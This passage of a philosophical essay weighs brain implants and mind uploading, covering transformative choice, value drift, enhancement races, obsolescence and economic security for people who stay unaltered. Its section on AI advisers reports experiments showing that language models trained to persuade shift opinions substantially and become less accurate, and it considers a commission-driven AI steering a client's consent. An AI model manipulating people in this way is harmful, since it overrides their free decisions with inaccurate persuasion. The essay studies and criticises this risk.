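Paul objects that people who decide like this are letting data about others replace their own point of view. Pettigrew replies that the data are evidence about how they would react. That seems right, but nobody has any data about uploading, and early data could mislead. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural therefore cannot assume that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. Similarly, the first people to upload might mostly be dying, or have always disliked having a body, and their ratings would be weak evidence of how a healthy lawyer would react.

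Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether we want to find out what the new experience is like. People who have never eaten durian, a fruit that some love and others hate, cannot know whether they will like it, but they can know whether they want to find out. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that makes an outcome good or bad. Ines would want a better reason for giving up her body than curiosity, which is enough for trying a fruit.

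### Averaging two selves

Pettigrew answers the second problem by thinking of a person as a series of selves with different values. The self making the decision now should average the values of all these selves, giving some more weight than others.

Suppose Ines rates her present life at 6 and would go on rating it at 6 if she stayed. She rates life as an upload at only 2, but once uploaded she would rate it at 10. Let *a* be the weight she gives to her present self, which leaves 1 − *a* for the later one. Staying scores 6 whatever the weights are. Uploading scores

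2*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 8*a*,

which is more than 6 only when *a* is below 0.5. She should upload only if her later self's opinion counts for more than her present one.

Pettigrew's own example is about a woman called Aneri, who is choosing between two jobs. She would rate conservation work at 6 throughout. She rates police work at 2, but research on new recruits suggests that the training makes people value conformity more, so she expects to rate it at 18 once she is used to it. She should join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. The higher the later rating, the less weight it needs. If Ines's upload would rate its life at *U*, uploading wins when

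1 − *a* > 4/(*U* − 2).

At a rating of 402, the later self would need only slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight.

This is worrying, because a technology that changes minds could raise *U* without improving anything else. In Pettigrew's political version of the problem, someone gives equal weight to their past, present and future selves. They could resist an oppressive government, an outcome all three selves rate at 6, or train themselves to like the oppression, an outcome their past and present selves rate at 2. If the training could raise the future self's rating above 14, the average would favour submission, a result Pettigrew finds intolerable.

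His remedy is to give future selves less weight the further their values are from the person's present ones. This would stop enormous ratings from deciding the outcome, provided the weight fell at least as fast as the rating rose. But the more uploading changed Ines, the less her later self's opinion would count, even though that self would have to live with the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections Paul made in 2022. Averaging treats the later self as a third party, though Ines is supposed to become that self. It also assumes that Ines's 6 and the upload's 10 are on the same scale. Pettigrew proposes ways of matching the scales, but it is hard to see how anyone could check such a match between a brain and a program.

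### Who sets the weight?

Pettigrew finds very few limits on how people may set the weights, and he thinks those few are closer to moral limits than to rational ones. If he is right, no expert can calculate the correct *a* for Ines. A government that set *a* close to 1 for everyone would in effect ban uploading, and one that set it close to 0 would be telling people to upload whenever they would end up liking it. Either way, officials would be imposing a preference without any special knowledge to support it.

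The later self cannot set the weight because she doesn't exist yet, and the clinic has an interest in the answer. That leaves Ines, who isn't neutral either but is the one who would be responsible for the decision.

Other people could still influence the result without changing the weights. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he splits that outcome by whether Sophie turns out to be introverted or extroverted, and allows for how his values would shift as he found out, adopting scores 0, even though the facts are the same. Pettigrew thinks he can solve this problem, but the problem gives some power to whoever lists the outcomes. If the clinic supplied Ines with software to help her decide, she would need to check whether a more detailed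 list changed the answer.

### Why later satisfaction proves little

Predicting that you will be glad you made a choice is a common but flawed way to justify it. Pettigrew shows this with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would be glad afterwards either way, because she would love whichever child she had, so her future gladness is no reason to conceive now.

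The problem gets worse when an upgrade directly makes people more satisfied. Suppose half of all upgrades benefit the people who get them, and 95 per cent of those people are glad afterwards. If only 20 per cent of the others are glad, a glad customer has an 83 per cent chance of having benefited. But if the upgrade also makes people easier to please, so that 90 per cent of the others are glad, that chance falls to 51 per cent, and even sincere testimony would be almost worthless as evidence of benefit.

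Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later found a problem with this test. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) illustrates the problem with a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is happy about it. In another paper, Pettigrew observes that the manipulation passes the test only because it changed the man's values, and he looks for a replacement test based on his account of averaging.

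This does not make all later satisfaction suspect. Someone who studies classical music for ten years may come to love it because they now hear things in it that they used to miss. It helps to ask whether the process would have left the person satisfied even if the result had been bad. Ten years of study probably would not make anyone love a badly tuned piano, but a device that adjusted its owner's mood might.

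### Minds that can rewrite themselves

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines an extreme version of this possibility, in which superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. Machines do everything better than people can, and human nature "becomes fully malleable". People would then have what Bostrom calls "autopotency", which *New Book Summary* explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states. They would not need to study, because an AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

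In such a world, Ines could change *U* itself. She could give almost any life a rating of 10 by changing how she felt about it, so her ratings would no longer help her choose between lives, and she would need some other standard.

According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom expects that intense experiences of beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, and that AI could design challenges to occupy people's enlarged abilities. He also suggests that a life could be meaningful because the person loved and appreciated what was good, even if they no longer produced anything useful. This last standard is the most helpful here because it distinguishes enjoying something worth enjoying from merely having one's enjoyment increased.

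But someone who can edit their feelings can probably also edit their opinions about what is worth enjoying. Hammerton complains that Bostrom defends no way of weighing these goods against one another. That may be reasonable in an exploratory book, but people who could edit themselves would need an answer before they started, because their first edits could determine how they judged later ones. They would be prudent to improve their knowledge and reasoning first and change their basic values last, if at all.

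### Change by small steps

Few people would face a single choice as stark as Dracula's. *The Gentle Romance*, a January 2025 story by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, shows how someone might end up with a very different kind of mind without making such a choice.

The story begins with a lonely programmer who owns augmented reality glasses but keeps the built-in AI assistant switched off because he hates the thought of it watching him. He soon turns it on because it is more convenient than his other apps. When it predicts that he will live in virtual worlds, he objects that his future self won't be recognisable in any way that people want today. It answers that he will look back and love the person he is now. Later he adopts an AI model of his own reasoning, which predicts what he would think after longer reflection. He resents this at first, but it saves him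 days of work. He then adopts a brain scanner and a surgical implant, which he spends weeks considering. By the time he and his wife upload, his biological brain is a small and slow part of him, and he "barely feels the transition". They merge into one mind, which joins a larger group mind. At the end he looks back on his younger self with love, as the assistant predicted.

Ngo makes most of the steps attractive. The man becomes kinder to himself, makes friends and falls in love. But the person he was at the beginning would almost certainly have refused the end point, and that person never had to decide about it.

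A simple model shows how this can happen. A person's values start at 0 on a line. The person will accept any change that moves them by up to 10 from wherever they are, but at the start they would refuse to end up beyond 30. If each upgrade moves them by 5, every step is well within what they will accept, yet the seventh takes them to 35, past their original limit.

It may not be a mistake to change beyond what one would once have accepted. Ordinary love also changes people through steps that seem too small to matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Blackford adds that if earlier generations had foreseen how values would change, they might have prevented changes that people now welcome, such as the rejection of many old reasons for going to war. A rule against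 changing beyond what one would once have accepted would hold adults to the opinions they had as children.

Still, some kinds of drift are worse than others. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. In aspiration, someone works towards a role they can already partly see, such as being a doctor, while in adventure they set off without knowing what they will become. The man in Ngo's story does neither, since he is only solving the next problem. He also relies more and more on the assistant and its successors to interpret his own feelings. That kind of drift deserves more suspicion than drift that comes from friends and books, because a company could steer it.

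In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom writes as a transformed being who assures human readers that they can advance one step at a time and will never have to throw themselves over a precipice. Small steps give people a chance to notice errors, but if they compare each step only with the one before, they will not notice how much they have changed overall. The implant in Ngo's story makes its user check every edit two or three times, but the last edit has always changed the person who does the checking. People who want to control drift should write down what they care about at the start and reread it at fixed intervals. They need not follow it, but they should be able to explain where they no longer agree with it and why.

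### When the adviser is a persuasive machine

Informed consent normally requires that patients receive the relevant facts, understand them and decide freely. In a transformative choice, nobody can tell patients what the new life is like, which is one of the most important facts. At most, a clinic can get consent from someone who understands that this fact is missing. Advanced AI also threatens patients' ability to decide freely, because an AI adviser could be more persuasive than any human.

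The largest experiment on AI persuasion so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

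In a smaller experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political views. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a person 64 per cent of the time when it had these facts. Without them, it did about as well as a person. The results of the two experiments therefore differ somewhat on how much personal information helps.

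Both studies measured opinions about public issues after brief conversations, and changing someone's mind about a tax is much easier than getting them to give up their body. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and an assistant that had advised Ines for years would know far more about her than her age and politics. Its advice would be especially bad if its maker earned a commission on each upload.

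If an adviser could have talked Ines into either answer, her agreement would mostly reflect what somebody had told the adviser to aim for. Persuasion is not wrong in itself, since a good argument ought to persuade. Developers could test whether a system can talk people into either answer by having it argue for uploading with some volunteers and against it with others. If nearly everyone ended up agreeing with the side they heard, no clinic should accept a customer's consent based on a conversation with that system.

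### Which safeguards would help?

Trial periods are the most direct response to Paul's problem, because they let people find out what a change is like. They would work fairly well for a memory implant that a doctor could switch off. Ines should make her final decision after some weeks with the implant off, when she has had the experience but is no longer under the implant's influence. The trial might still have changed her, because, as Paul points out, an experience can be impossible to undo even when the action is reversible. Nobody could try out a destructive scan. A scan that spared the brain would give the upload a trial, but the Ines who remained in her body would learn only what the upload told her.

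Reversibility limits the damage from a bad choice, as long as the person still wants to reverse it. Implant makers should have to publish how many users have had their implants switched off. If nobody ever has, the implant may be excellent, or it may remove the wish to be without it. Someone who uploads through a destructive scan has no brain to return to, but the upload might be able to save a copy of itself before each later edit, which would make those edits easier to undo than changes to a brain.

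Waiting times protect people from sales pressure and passing moods. In Hackenburg's experiments, only 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so a compulsory delay could remove much of an adviser's influence if the adviser stayed silent in the meantime. Waiting does nothing about drift and cannot show anyone what a new life is like, but it works as well for uploading as for any other change.

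An advance directive would let Ines give instructions that still applied after she had changed. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of Pyotr, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. Pyotr signs a document that gives the land to the peasants. Because he fears losing his ideals, he makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. He later loses his ideals and asks her to cancel the document, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Ines could similarly instruct a doctor to switch off her implant if she lost interest in her family, whatever she said at the time.

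Pettigrew is unsure whether this protects autonomy or reduces it. Ines is directing her own life if the autonomous being is the whole person, but she is taking options away from someone else if it is each separate self. Pettigrew also warns that following old plans strictly would stop people from ever acting on new values. A reasonable compromise is for the directive to trigger a pause and an independent review without forcing a reversal. For an upload, a directive could limit copying and editing for the first few years, but it could not order the upload's deletion, which might kill a conscious being who wanted to live.

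Independent advisers, like the counsellors suggested earlier for destructive scans, need to be paid by someone other than the clinic and earn the same whatever the customer decides. They could also check the clinic's factual claims, which is especially useful if the most persuasive AI systems are the least accurate. A human adviser might lose an argument with a superintelligence, so the customer should have some meetings with no AI present. Advisers can also help people who are considering uploading, but they know no more than anyone else about what being uploaded is like.

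Testimony from people who have already changed is the weakest of the six when they only say how happy they are. Paul notes that vampires are not known for honesty, and that Dracula's kiss may have altered their desires. Testimony is more useful when it covers things others can check, such as whether the person still sees old friends or keeps up the work they cared about. The best witnesses are people who have changed and then changed back, because they have lived both ways. Implants could produce many such witnesses, but destructive uploading could not produce any.

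Ines could therefore choose an implant roughly as people choose a career, with some experience and a way back. With a destructive upload, the safeguards could protect her from haste and salespeople, but she would still be gambling. That is a reason for her to hesitate, and for the clinic to tell her that she would be gambling. It is a weaker reason for a government to forbid the choice, since officials would know no more than she does about the life she would give up or the one she would get.

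## Can staying unaltered remain a real option?

Jonas, the law student who wants no implant, has so far had the easier position. Nobody may operate on him against his will, and he needs no help to stay as he is. But refusing may put him at a greater disadvantage each year as more people accept implants.

In Hankyoreh's *서울대 졸업장보다 뇌 속 ‘칩’ 등급 본다?* (2026), the futurist Sohn Hyun-joo imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. The candidate studied mathematics at the country's most prestigious university, but the interviewer isn't interested in his degree. She looks up the model of his brain chip with smart glasses and asks which grade he plans to have fitted over the next three years. Several US states have laws against compelled implants, but such a law would not help him, because he is under indirect coercion. This is pressure to accept a change that nobody orders, because a person would lose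 too much by refusing.

This pressure is strongest when the change is a positional good, meaning that its value to the holder depends on having more of it than others do. A place at the front of a queue is positional because it only helps if other people are behind, whereas good health is worth having even if everyone else is healthy. A memory implant would be partly positional, because Ines would enjoy remembering more but would also do better than Jonas in exams.

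The pressure to get implants is still hypothetical. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, think it will matter more in armies than in civilian life for the foreseeable future. They expect civilian employers to start with headsets that monitor attention, and they doubt that requiring one is obviously worse than requiring staff to attend a training course. The difficulty for Jonas is that the pressure could become severe even if no one requires anything.

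### One hundred people and twenty posts

Suppose that 100 people compete for 20 posts, each worth 100 to whoever gets it. Each person who augments loses 15 through risk and regret. Employers hire augmented applicants first and choose at random among equals.

If nobody augments, everyone has a one-in-five chance of a post and expects 20. If everyone augments, the chance is still one in five, but each person has paid 15 to augment and expects only 5. They would all prefer the first outcome, yet each does better by augmenting, whatever the others do.

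| Others who have augmented | What you expect if you refuse | What you expect if you augment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 85 |
| 19 | 1.2 | 85 |
| 50 | 0 | 24.2 |
| 99 | 0 | 5 |

For instance, when 19 others have augmented, someone who refuses is competing with 80 other unaltered people for the one remaining post. Once everyone has augmented, the group has spent 1,500 to fill the same 20 posts, even though each person was free to refuse and none made a mistake.

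The pressure reaches everyone only if a post is worth more than 75. Giving in would gain the last person to hold out a one-in-five chance of a post, so they would be better off giving in when a fifth of the post's value is more than 15.

### Would an equal income or shared posts help?

Suppose the government pays everyone a basic income of 30. If everyone else has augmented, a person who refuses has 30 instead of nothing, and a person who augments expects 35 instead of 5. Augmenting still brings an expected gain of 5. An equal payment of any size would leave that gain unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both choices.

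The income does let people survive if they refuse, which is important in itself. It might also weaken the race if people with a secure income cared less about getting a post. For example, if a post's worth fell from 100 to 60, the race would stop at 80 people, because the next person could not expect to recover the cost.

Dividing the posts between augmented and unaltered people in proportion to their numbers removes the incentive to augment. If 40 people augment, they compete for 8 posts and the other 60 compete for 12, so everyone again has a one-in-five chance. An augmented person expects 5 and an unaltered person expects 20, however many people augment.

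People could still augment for reasons of their own. Suppose Ines would value better recall at 30, apart from its effect on her career. Under a ban on implants, she and Jonas would each expect 20. With shared posts, he would still expect 20, but she would expect 20 − 15 + 30 = 35. In this example, sharing the posts protects Jonas as well as a ban would and is much better for Ines.

Sharing the posts reduces output if augmented people do the work better. Suppose the posts are for surgeons, and each augmented surgeon is worth an extra 40 to the public because they make fewer mistakes. If sharing means that nobody augments, the public loses 20 × 40 = 800. The open race would provide that 800 but cost 1,500, because 80 of the people who augmented would get no post. If the benefit were more than 75 per surgeon, the race would be better overall than sharing, and patients could fairly complain that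 the rule put surgeons' careers ahead of patients' lives.

A hospital could avoid most of this waste by filling the posts first and offering the augmentation afterwards. Only 20 people would then face the cost, a total of 300, for the same benefit of 800. The public could afford to compensate those who accepted, and those who declined would keep their jobs. This is a reasonable model for professions with a single large employer, but it would be much harder to apply in an open market, where a firm or country that hired only augmented people could undercut the rest.

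### What athletes do

Sport is the closest thing to an existing test, because medals are positional and the drugs carry real risks. In the example, anti-doping rules would have to be very strict. When nobody else dopes, a doper expects 85 and a clean athlete expects 20, so the expected penalty must exceed 65 to deter the first person from doping. If tests catch one doper in ten, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 650, the value of six and a half posts.

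Even a strict rule against doping can fail if athletes stop trusting one another to follow it. Suppose penalties raise the total an athlete loses by doping from 15 to 90. If nobody else dopes, a clean athlete expects 20 and a doper expects 10, so nobody starts. But if a dozen rivals already dope, a clean athlete expects only about 9 and would do better by doping too. The rule therefore works only while athletes believe that others are following it.

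Nobody knows exactly how many athletes dope. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics, 0.5 per cent of official tests were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. Researchers also surveyed the athletes there in two ways that hid individual answers. One survey used a random procedure to decide whether each athlete answered a question about doping or a harmless one, and it led to an estimate that 43.6 per cent had doped in the past year. The other gave athletes five statements. Four were about birthdays, each with an even chance of being true, and the fifth was an admission of doping. Athletes reported only how many of the five were true. The birthdays add two to the count on average, so

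share who doped = average count − 2.

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, report that the count gave 21.2 per cent, about half the estimate from the random procedure. The gap was wider at the Pan-Arab Games later that year, where the random procedure gave 57.1 per cent and the count 10.6 per cent. They warn against assuming that the higher figure is closer to the truth, because nearly a third of the answers at the World Championships showed signs that athletes had not followed the instructions.

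*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. In samples covering several sports, an estimated 22.6 per cent of competitive athletes had doped at some time, compared with 12.7 per cent in samples from a single sport. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that 6.5 to 9.2 per cent of American elite athletes said, when asked directly, that they had doped in the past year. The true share is probably higher, because people underreport cheating.

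On nearly all of these estimates, most athletes refuse to dope even though refusing puts them at a disadvantage. This is good news for Jonas, because it suggests that people can resist indirect coercion when a shared rule supports them. But the surveys cover only athletes who are still competing, so they leave out anyone who quit the sport rather than take steroids.

The Enhanced Games showed what happens without the rule. They were held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with events in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. According to an article from Bangor University (2026), the founder, Aron D'Souza, had presented enhancement as a matter of individual freedom and promised faster and stronger athletes than anyone had seen. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that 38 of the 42 athletes had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks, according to the organisers. Winning an event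 paid $250,000, and beating a world record paid another $1 million.

Athletes beat only one record time in 22 events at the Enhanced Games. Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, wearing a suit that the Olympics banned long ago. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that three athletes who said they had taken no performance-enhancing drugs won their events. One was the sprinter Fred Kerley, who ran the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, 0.21 seconds slower than his personal best.

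This suggests that when an enhancement is modest, differences in talent and training can outweigh it, so people who refuse it can still win. They would have much less chance against an implant that took recall far beyond the natural range. The results do not show that the drugs are useless, because eight weeks is a short time, the fields were small, nobody assigned the athletes to groups at random, and there were 13 personal bests.

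The disappointing results may not reduce the pressure either. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports that Armstrong, who raced clean and won the 50 metres backstroke, said afterwards that eight members of the US national team had asked how to enter the next games. They may want the prize money more than the drugs. Promoters of the games had also argued from the assumption that doping is common in ordinary sport, but *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* concludes that most athletes competing under anti-doping rules do not dope. Claims that everyone already dopes could convince athletes that staying clean no longer makes sense.

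Sports organisations can hold separate competitions for athletes who dope and athletes who don't. The labour market has no good equivalent, because someone who needs a lawyer has little reason to consider only unaltered ones.

### Upgrades that go out of date

Many augmentations would be harder to undo or replace than a drug, which an athlete can stop taking. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this would trap the people who accept them. He assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best ones look clumsy within five years and are badly out of date within ten. Enhanced people would then be ahead of everyone else only briefly before falling behind for the rest of their lives.

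They could avoid this by continuing to upgrade, but Sparrow gives several reasons why they often could not. Surgery leaves scar tissue and may damage nerves that the next device needs. Some implants might work only if a child's brain learns to use them early, as cochlear implants do for children born deaf. And the newest device might always be so expensive that most people could afford it only once. Genes are the clearest case, because parents would have one chance to edit an embryo, and a child conceived in 2030 would have worse enhancements than one conceived in 2035 (Sparrow, 2019, *Yesterday's Child*).

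People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years at the height of their powers relative to others. Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, when they would work frantically to prepare for the decline. Living longer would make things worse by adding years of being out of date. Some people could even end up worse off than if they had never changed. For example, someone whose implant gave direct access to the internet might never learn to read, and would be in serious trouble if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

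Sparrow's argument goes further than the 100-person example, because the race can happen even if nobody cares about rank. People might accept an implant just to get a better memory, and still lose their jobs to younger people with better implants. Sparrow concludes that it can be rational both to accept an enhancement if it is available and to prefer that nobody could have it. A majority could then be justified in restricting it for everyone.

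One reply is that enhanced people might produce so much wealth that a government could tax them and leave everyone better off, including people with old implants. Sparrow accepts that this is possible, but argues that once people's basic needs are met, they care at least as much about how they compare with others as about how much they have. He notes that researchers still dispute this. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher argues that obsolescence is a real problem that supporters of enhancement have neglected, but not a decisive reason to reject enhancement.

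The argument also depends on the pace of progress, which advanced AI makes very hard to predict. Sparrow sets aside both slow progress, which people could adapt to, and runaway acceleration. A superintelligence might produce a better implant every month, or it might design implants as easy to replace as a battery.

If Sparrow is right, getting augmented would give Jonas little security, and he has more potential allies than he seems to. If people have the newest implants for only 3 years of a 45-year career, about 93 per cent of workers are behind at any time. Most augmented people would therefore have a selfish reason to support rules that protect workers who cannot keep up. Dividing posts only between augmented and unaugmented people would not protect them enough, because those with the newest implants would still win nearly all the posts set aside for augmented people.

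### What competition could remove

Bostrom's 2004 article "The Future of Human Evolution" describes how competition could remove things people value even if nobody wants to lose them. In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard software modules that do it better. Each replacement makes them more productive, but eventually nobody conscious may be left. In another scenario, people who spend time on humour, love, games and art gradually lose out to people who only work.

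Even a small disadvantage in growth can greatly reduce a group's share of the population. Suppose two groups of uploads start equal in number. One works all the time and grows by 10 per cent in each period, while the other keeps some time for music and friendship and grows by 9 per cent. The second group falls from half the population to 29 per cent after 100 periods, and to about 1 per cent after 500. This happens without anyone attacking them, and even though they may enjoy their lives more than the first group does.

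For biological people, 500 generations would take more than ten thousand years, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules. Uploads could copy themselves in minutes, so for them it might take very little time. The argument also assumes that growth decides who survives. A small group with secure property could last indefinitely beside a much larger one, as many religious communities do. Bostrom's own solution is to have a single authority at the highest level, which could be a world government or an AI, control evolution. That would end the competition, but unaltered people would depend entirely on that authority.

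### Could a joined brain keep up with a machine?

Elon Musk argues, in Erler and Müller's summary, that progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. If he is right, Jonas is refusing the only thing that could keep him useful, though a machine alone may still outperform a brain joined to one.

Suppose that a fraction *h* of a task has to pass through the brain, and that the machine does the rest *s* times faster than the brain could. Compared with the brain alone, the pair is faster by a factor of

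1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If a person works with a machine 1,000 times faster than the brain, and a tenth of the work still passes through the brain, the pair is only about 10 times faster than the brain alone. The machine alone would be 1,000 times faster. To keep up with such machines, the person has to pass less and less of the work through the brain, and ends up contributing very little.

For some years after chess computers became stronger than the best human players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. As the programs improved, the person contributed less of value, and overruling the program became more likely to be a mistake.

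The calculation covers only speed, and the brain might supply something else, such as judgement about what is worth doing. People may well want to keep that judgement for themselves, but they can tell a machine what they want in ordinary language without being altered. Augmentation would help a supervisor who had to understand the machine's work quickly, though not if the machine were thousands of times faster than the supervisor.

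So augmentation would probably give Ines a higher rank among people without making her the equal of an advanced AI. If AI did nearly all the work, employers would have no reason to prefer her to Jonas, because they would need neither. In the 100-person example, this is like lowering the value of a post. Once a post is worth less than 18.75, augmenting is not worthwhile for even one person. The race for jobs that frightens people most might therefore last only while people with implants are useful and people without them are not.

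Other races would continue, because AI cannot make more of what people are competing for. A country can have only one head of government, and only a few people can be the most admired in a town. Ines might still want an implant to impress voters or to become a trusted adviser to the owners of the largest AI companies. The race for influence is the most dangerous for unaltered people, because its winners could decide what everyone else has to live on.

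### What would unaltered people live on?

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines that uploading arrives before other forms of human-level AI. Employers copy a few hundred of the most productive people many times, and these emulations, or ems, do almost all the work. Because anyone can make another copy, competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running one. If an em can do Jonas's job for £2 an hour, nobody will pay Jonas much more than that, so he could still find work but couldn't live on the pay.

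Hanson expects most biological humans to live as retired people do, on what they own. The em economy might double in size every month, and £10,000 in shares that kept pace with it would grow to about £41 million in a year. Someone who started with no assets would still have none, so living this way would depend on owning some at the beginning, and many people today own almost none.

Owners could also lose what they have, because the people and machines trading with them might be much cleverer and could talk them into bad deals. Even prudent owners could fall behind. If shares return 20 per cent a year and an owner spends 5 per cent of the holding, the holding grows by 15 per cent. If the economy grows by 18 per cent, the holding shrinks by about 3 per cent a year relative to it. The owner could still afford food, but perhaps not land, whose price may rise as fast as the wealth of the richest.

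The ems might take the property of people who no longer contribute anything. Hanson thinks they would be reluctant to, because their own savings would depend on the same laws, and he points out that workers today seldom rob pensioners. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because workers expect to become pensioners and want the rules to be intact when they do, whereas ems would not expect to become biological again. But ems might remember being human, and some would have human relatives.

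A public dividend could pay everyone an equal amount, regardless of what they already owned. The state could fund it by taxing AI companies or holding shares in them, as in the scenario *AI 2040*. Alaska has paid a similar dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funds in each annual budget. If politicians who need votes can halve a popular dividend, one that depended on leaders who needed neither workers nor taxpayers would be less secure. People who worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing people, expect this kind of weakness.

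A government could also attach conditions to the dividend, for example by paying more to people who accepted an implant that lowered their medical costs. The health official in Sandberg's example, who wanted to cure disabled people to save money, would find such a condition reasonable. Jonas would be safer if the constitution fixed the dividend formula, and safer still if he personally owned shares that could not be taken away for refusing. But people can sell shares or lose them to fraud, while someone who loses one month's dividend still receives the next, so he would do best to have both.

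Some unaltered people could still earn money from customers who want a human to do the job. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and religious believers may prefer a human priest. This income would be fragile because it depends on taste. It also could not support everyone unless the customers had another source of income.

### Can an added option do harm?

So far, the harm to Jonas has come from losing a competition. According to some philosophical arguments, he could lose something even if he competed with nobody, simply because the implant became available.

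Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 essay, "Is More Choice Better than Less?", that an extra option can hurt people even if they are free to ignore it. A person who has a choice becomes responsible for the result, and other people may press them to choose a particular way. So employers might blame Jonas for his unaided memory once he could have had the implant.

David Velleman developed the point in "Against the Right to Die" (1992), which is about euthanasia. Someone who receives a dinner invitation can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent without having made a choice. In the same way, a patient who is given the option of dying loses the ability to go on living by default, even if they choose to live. Relatives who are tired or short of money may expect a reason, and a patient who cannot satisfy them may feel obliged to die. Velleman did not think euthanasia was always wrong, but he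 opposed giving patients an established right to it.

In "Harmful Options" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, considers how an added option affects the person who is offered it. A perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being offered a worse option, but a real one has to work to evaluate it. He observes that one line of code could play unbeatable chess if the winning move were always the only legal one. People also regret what they turned down and have to keep resisting temptation. If the clinic advertised to Jonas every day for forty years, he would have to refuse thousands of times, but accepting once might change him permanently.

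An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times describes parents who could remortgage their house again so that their child can keep up with enhanced classmates. They can decline, but they can't avoid the decision, and either way they may one day have to explain it to the child.

The simplest reply is that every important new option has done this. Contraception turned having children into something people could be asked to justify, and few people would give it up for that reason. If the argument ruled out implants, it would have ruled out contraception too, so it must instead be a reason to weigh against the benefits, which would be very large for some people. An implant that frightened Jonas might let someone with dementia recognise their family.

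Another reply is that the harm comes mostly from how other people react, so the law should restrain them and leave the option to augment alone. A government could forbid employers, insurers and schools to ask about implants or to treat refusal as negligence. Such rules would work well against demands that people justify their choice. They would do little about differences in performance, which employers can see without asking, or about repeated pressure from a spouse. They would not reduce temptation, although restrictions on advertising might.

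Sparrow's argument for a majority ban is harder to answer because it also appeals to freedom. The law cannot let some people accept an enhancement and also let others live in a world without it, so Sparrow thinks a society has to decide which choice matters more. But in the 100-person example, sharing the posts let Jonas refuse without being worse off and let Ines augment for her own reasons. A ban makes sense only if measures like that fail and the people it would stop have less at stake than the people it would protect.

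### When the old way disappears

People without smartphones have already faced a version of this, for reasons that had little to do with competition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many Chinese cities required people to show a health code on a phone before boarding a bus or entering a building. Some older people without smartphones could not travel or see a doctor, even though no law required them to own one. In November 2020 the central government told local authorities to accept other kinds of proof and to keep in-person services.

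In November 2025 the airline Ryanair stopped accepting boarding passes printed at home and switched to passes in its app. Passengers without a smartphone can still fly if they have checked in online, because airport staff will print a pass for them. This is a reasonable concession, but the airline could withdraw it.

Suppose a service counter costs £100,000 a year to run. That is £2 per user with 50,000 users, but £100 per user with 1,000. Each person who switches to an app makes the counter harder to justify for those who still use it, even if that person means no harm. The same economics would apply equally to brain implants. Sparrow notes a similar effect with enhancements, since technologies often become obsolete because other people stop adopting them.

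If most lawyers had implants that let them absorb a thousand pages in a minute, courts might allow the other side only an hour to reply to a document of that length. A lawyer without an implant would keep his licence and his right to appear but could not represent anyone. Neither an equal income nor reserved jobs would solve this. He would need a rule that courts, hospitals, banks and polling stations must remain usable by people with unaided brains, with everyone sharing the cost. Such a rule would be easiest to pass early, while most voters still used these services without implants.

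## Where must one person's freedom to change stop?

The remedies for competition left Ines free to change, but some choices need firmer limits. One person's decision about a mind could overwhelm an election, endanger a country, determine a child's future, or trap the person who made it.

### One upload and 134 million voters

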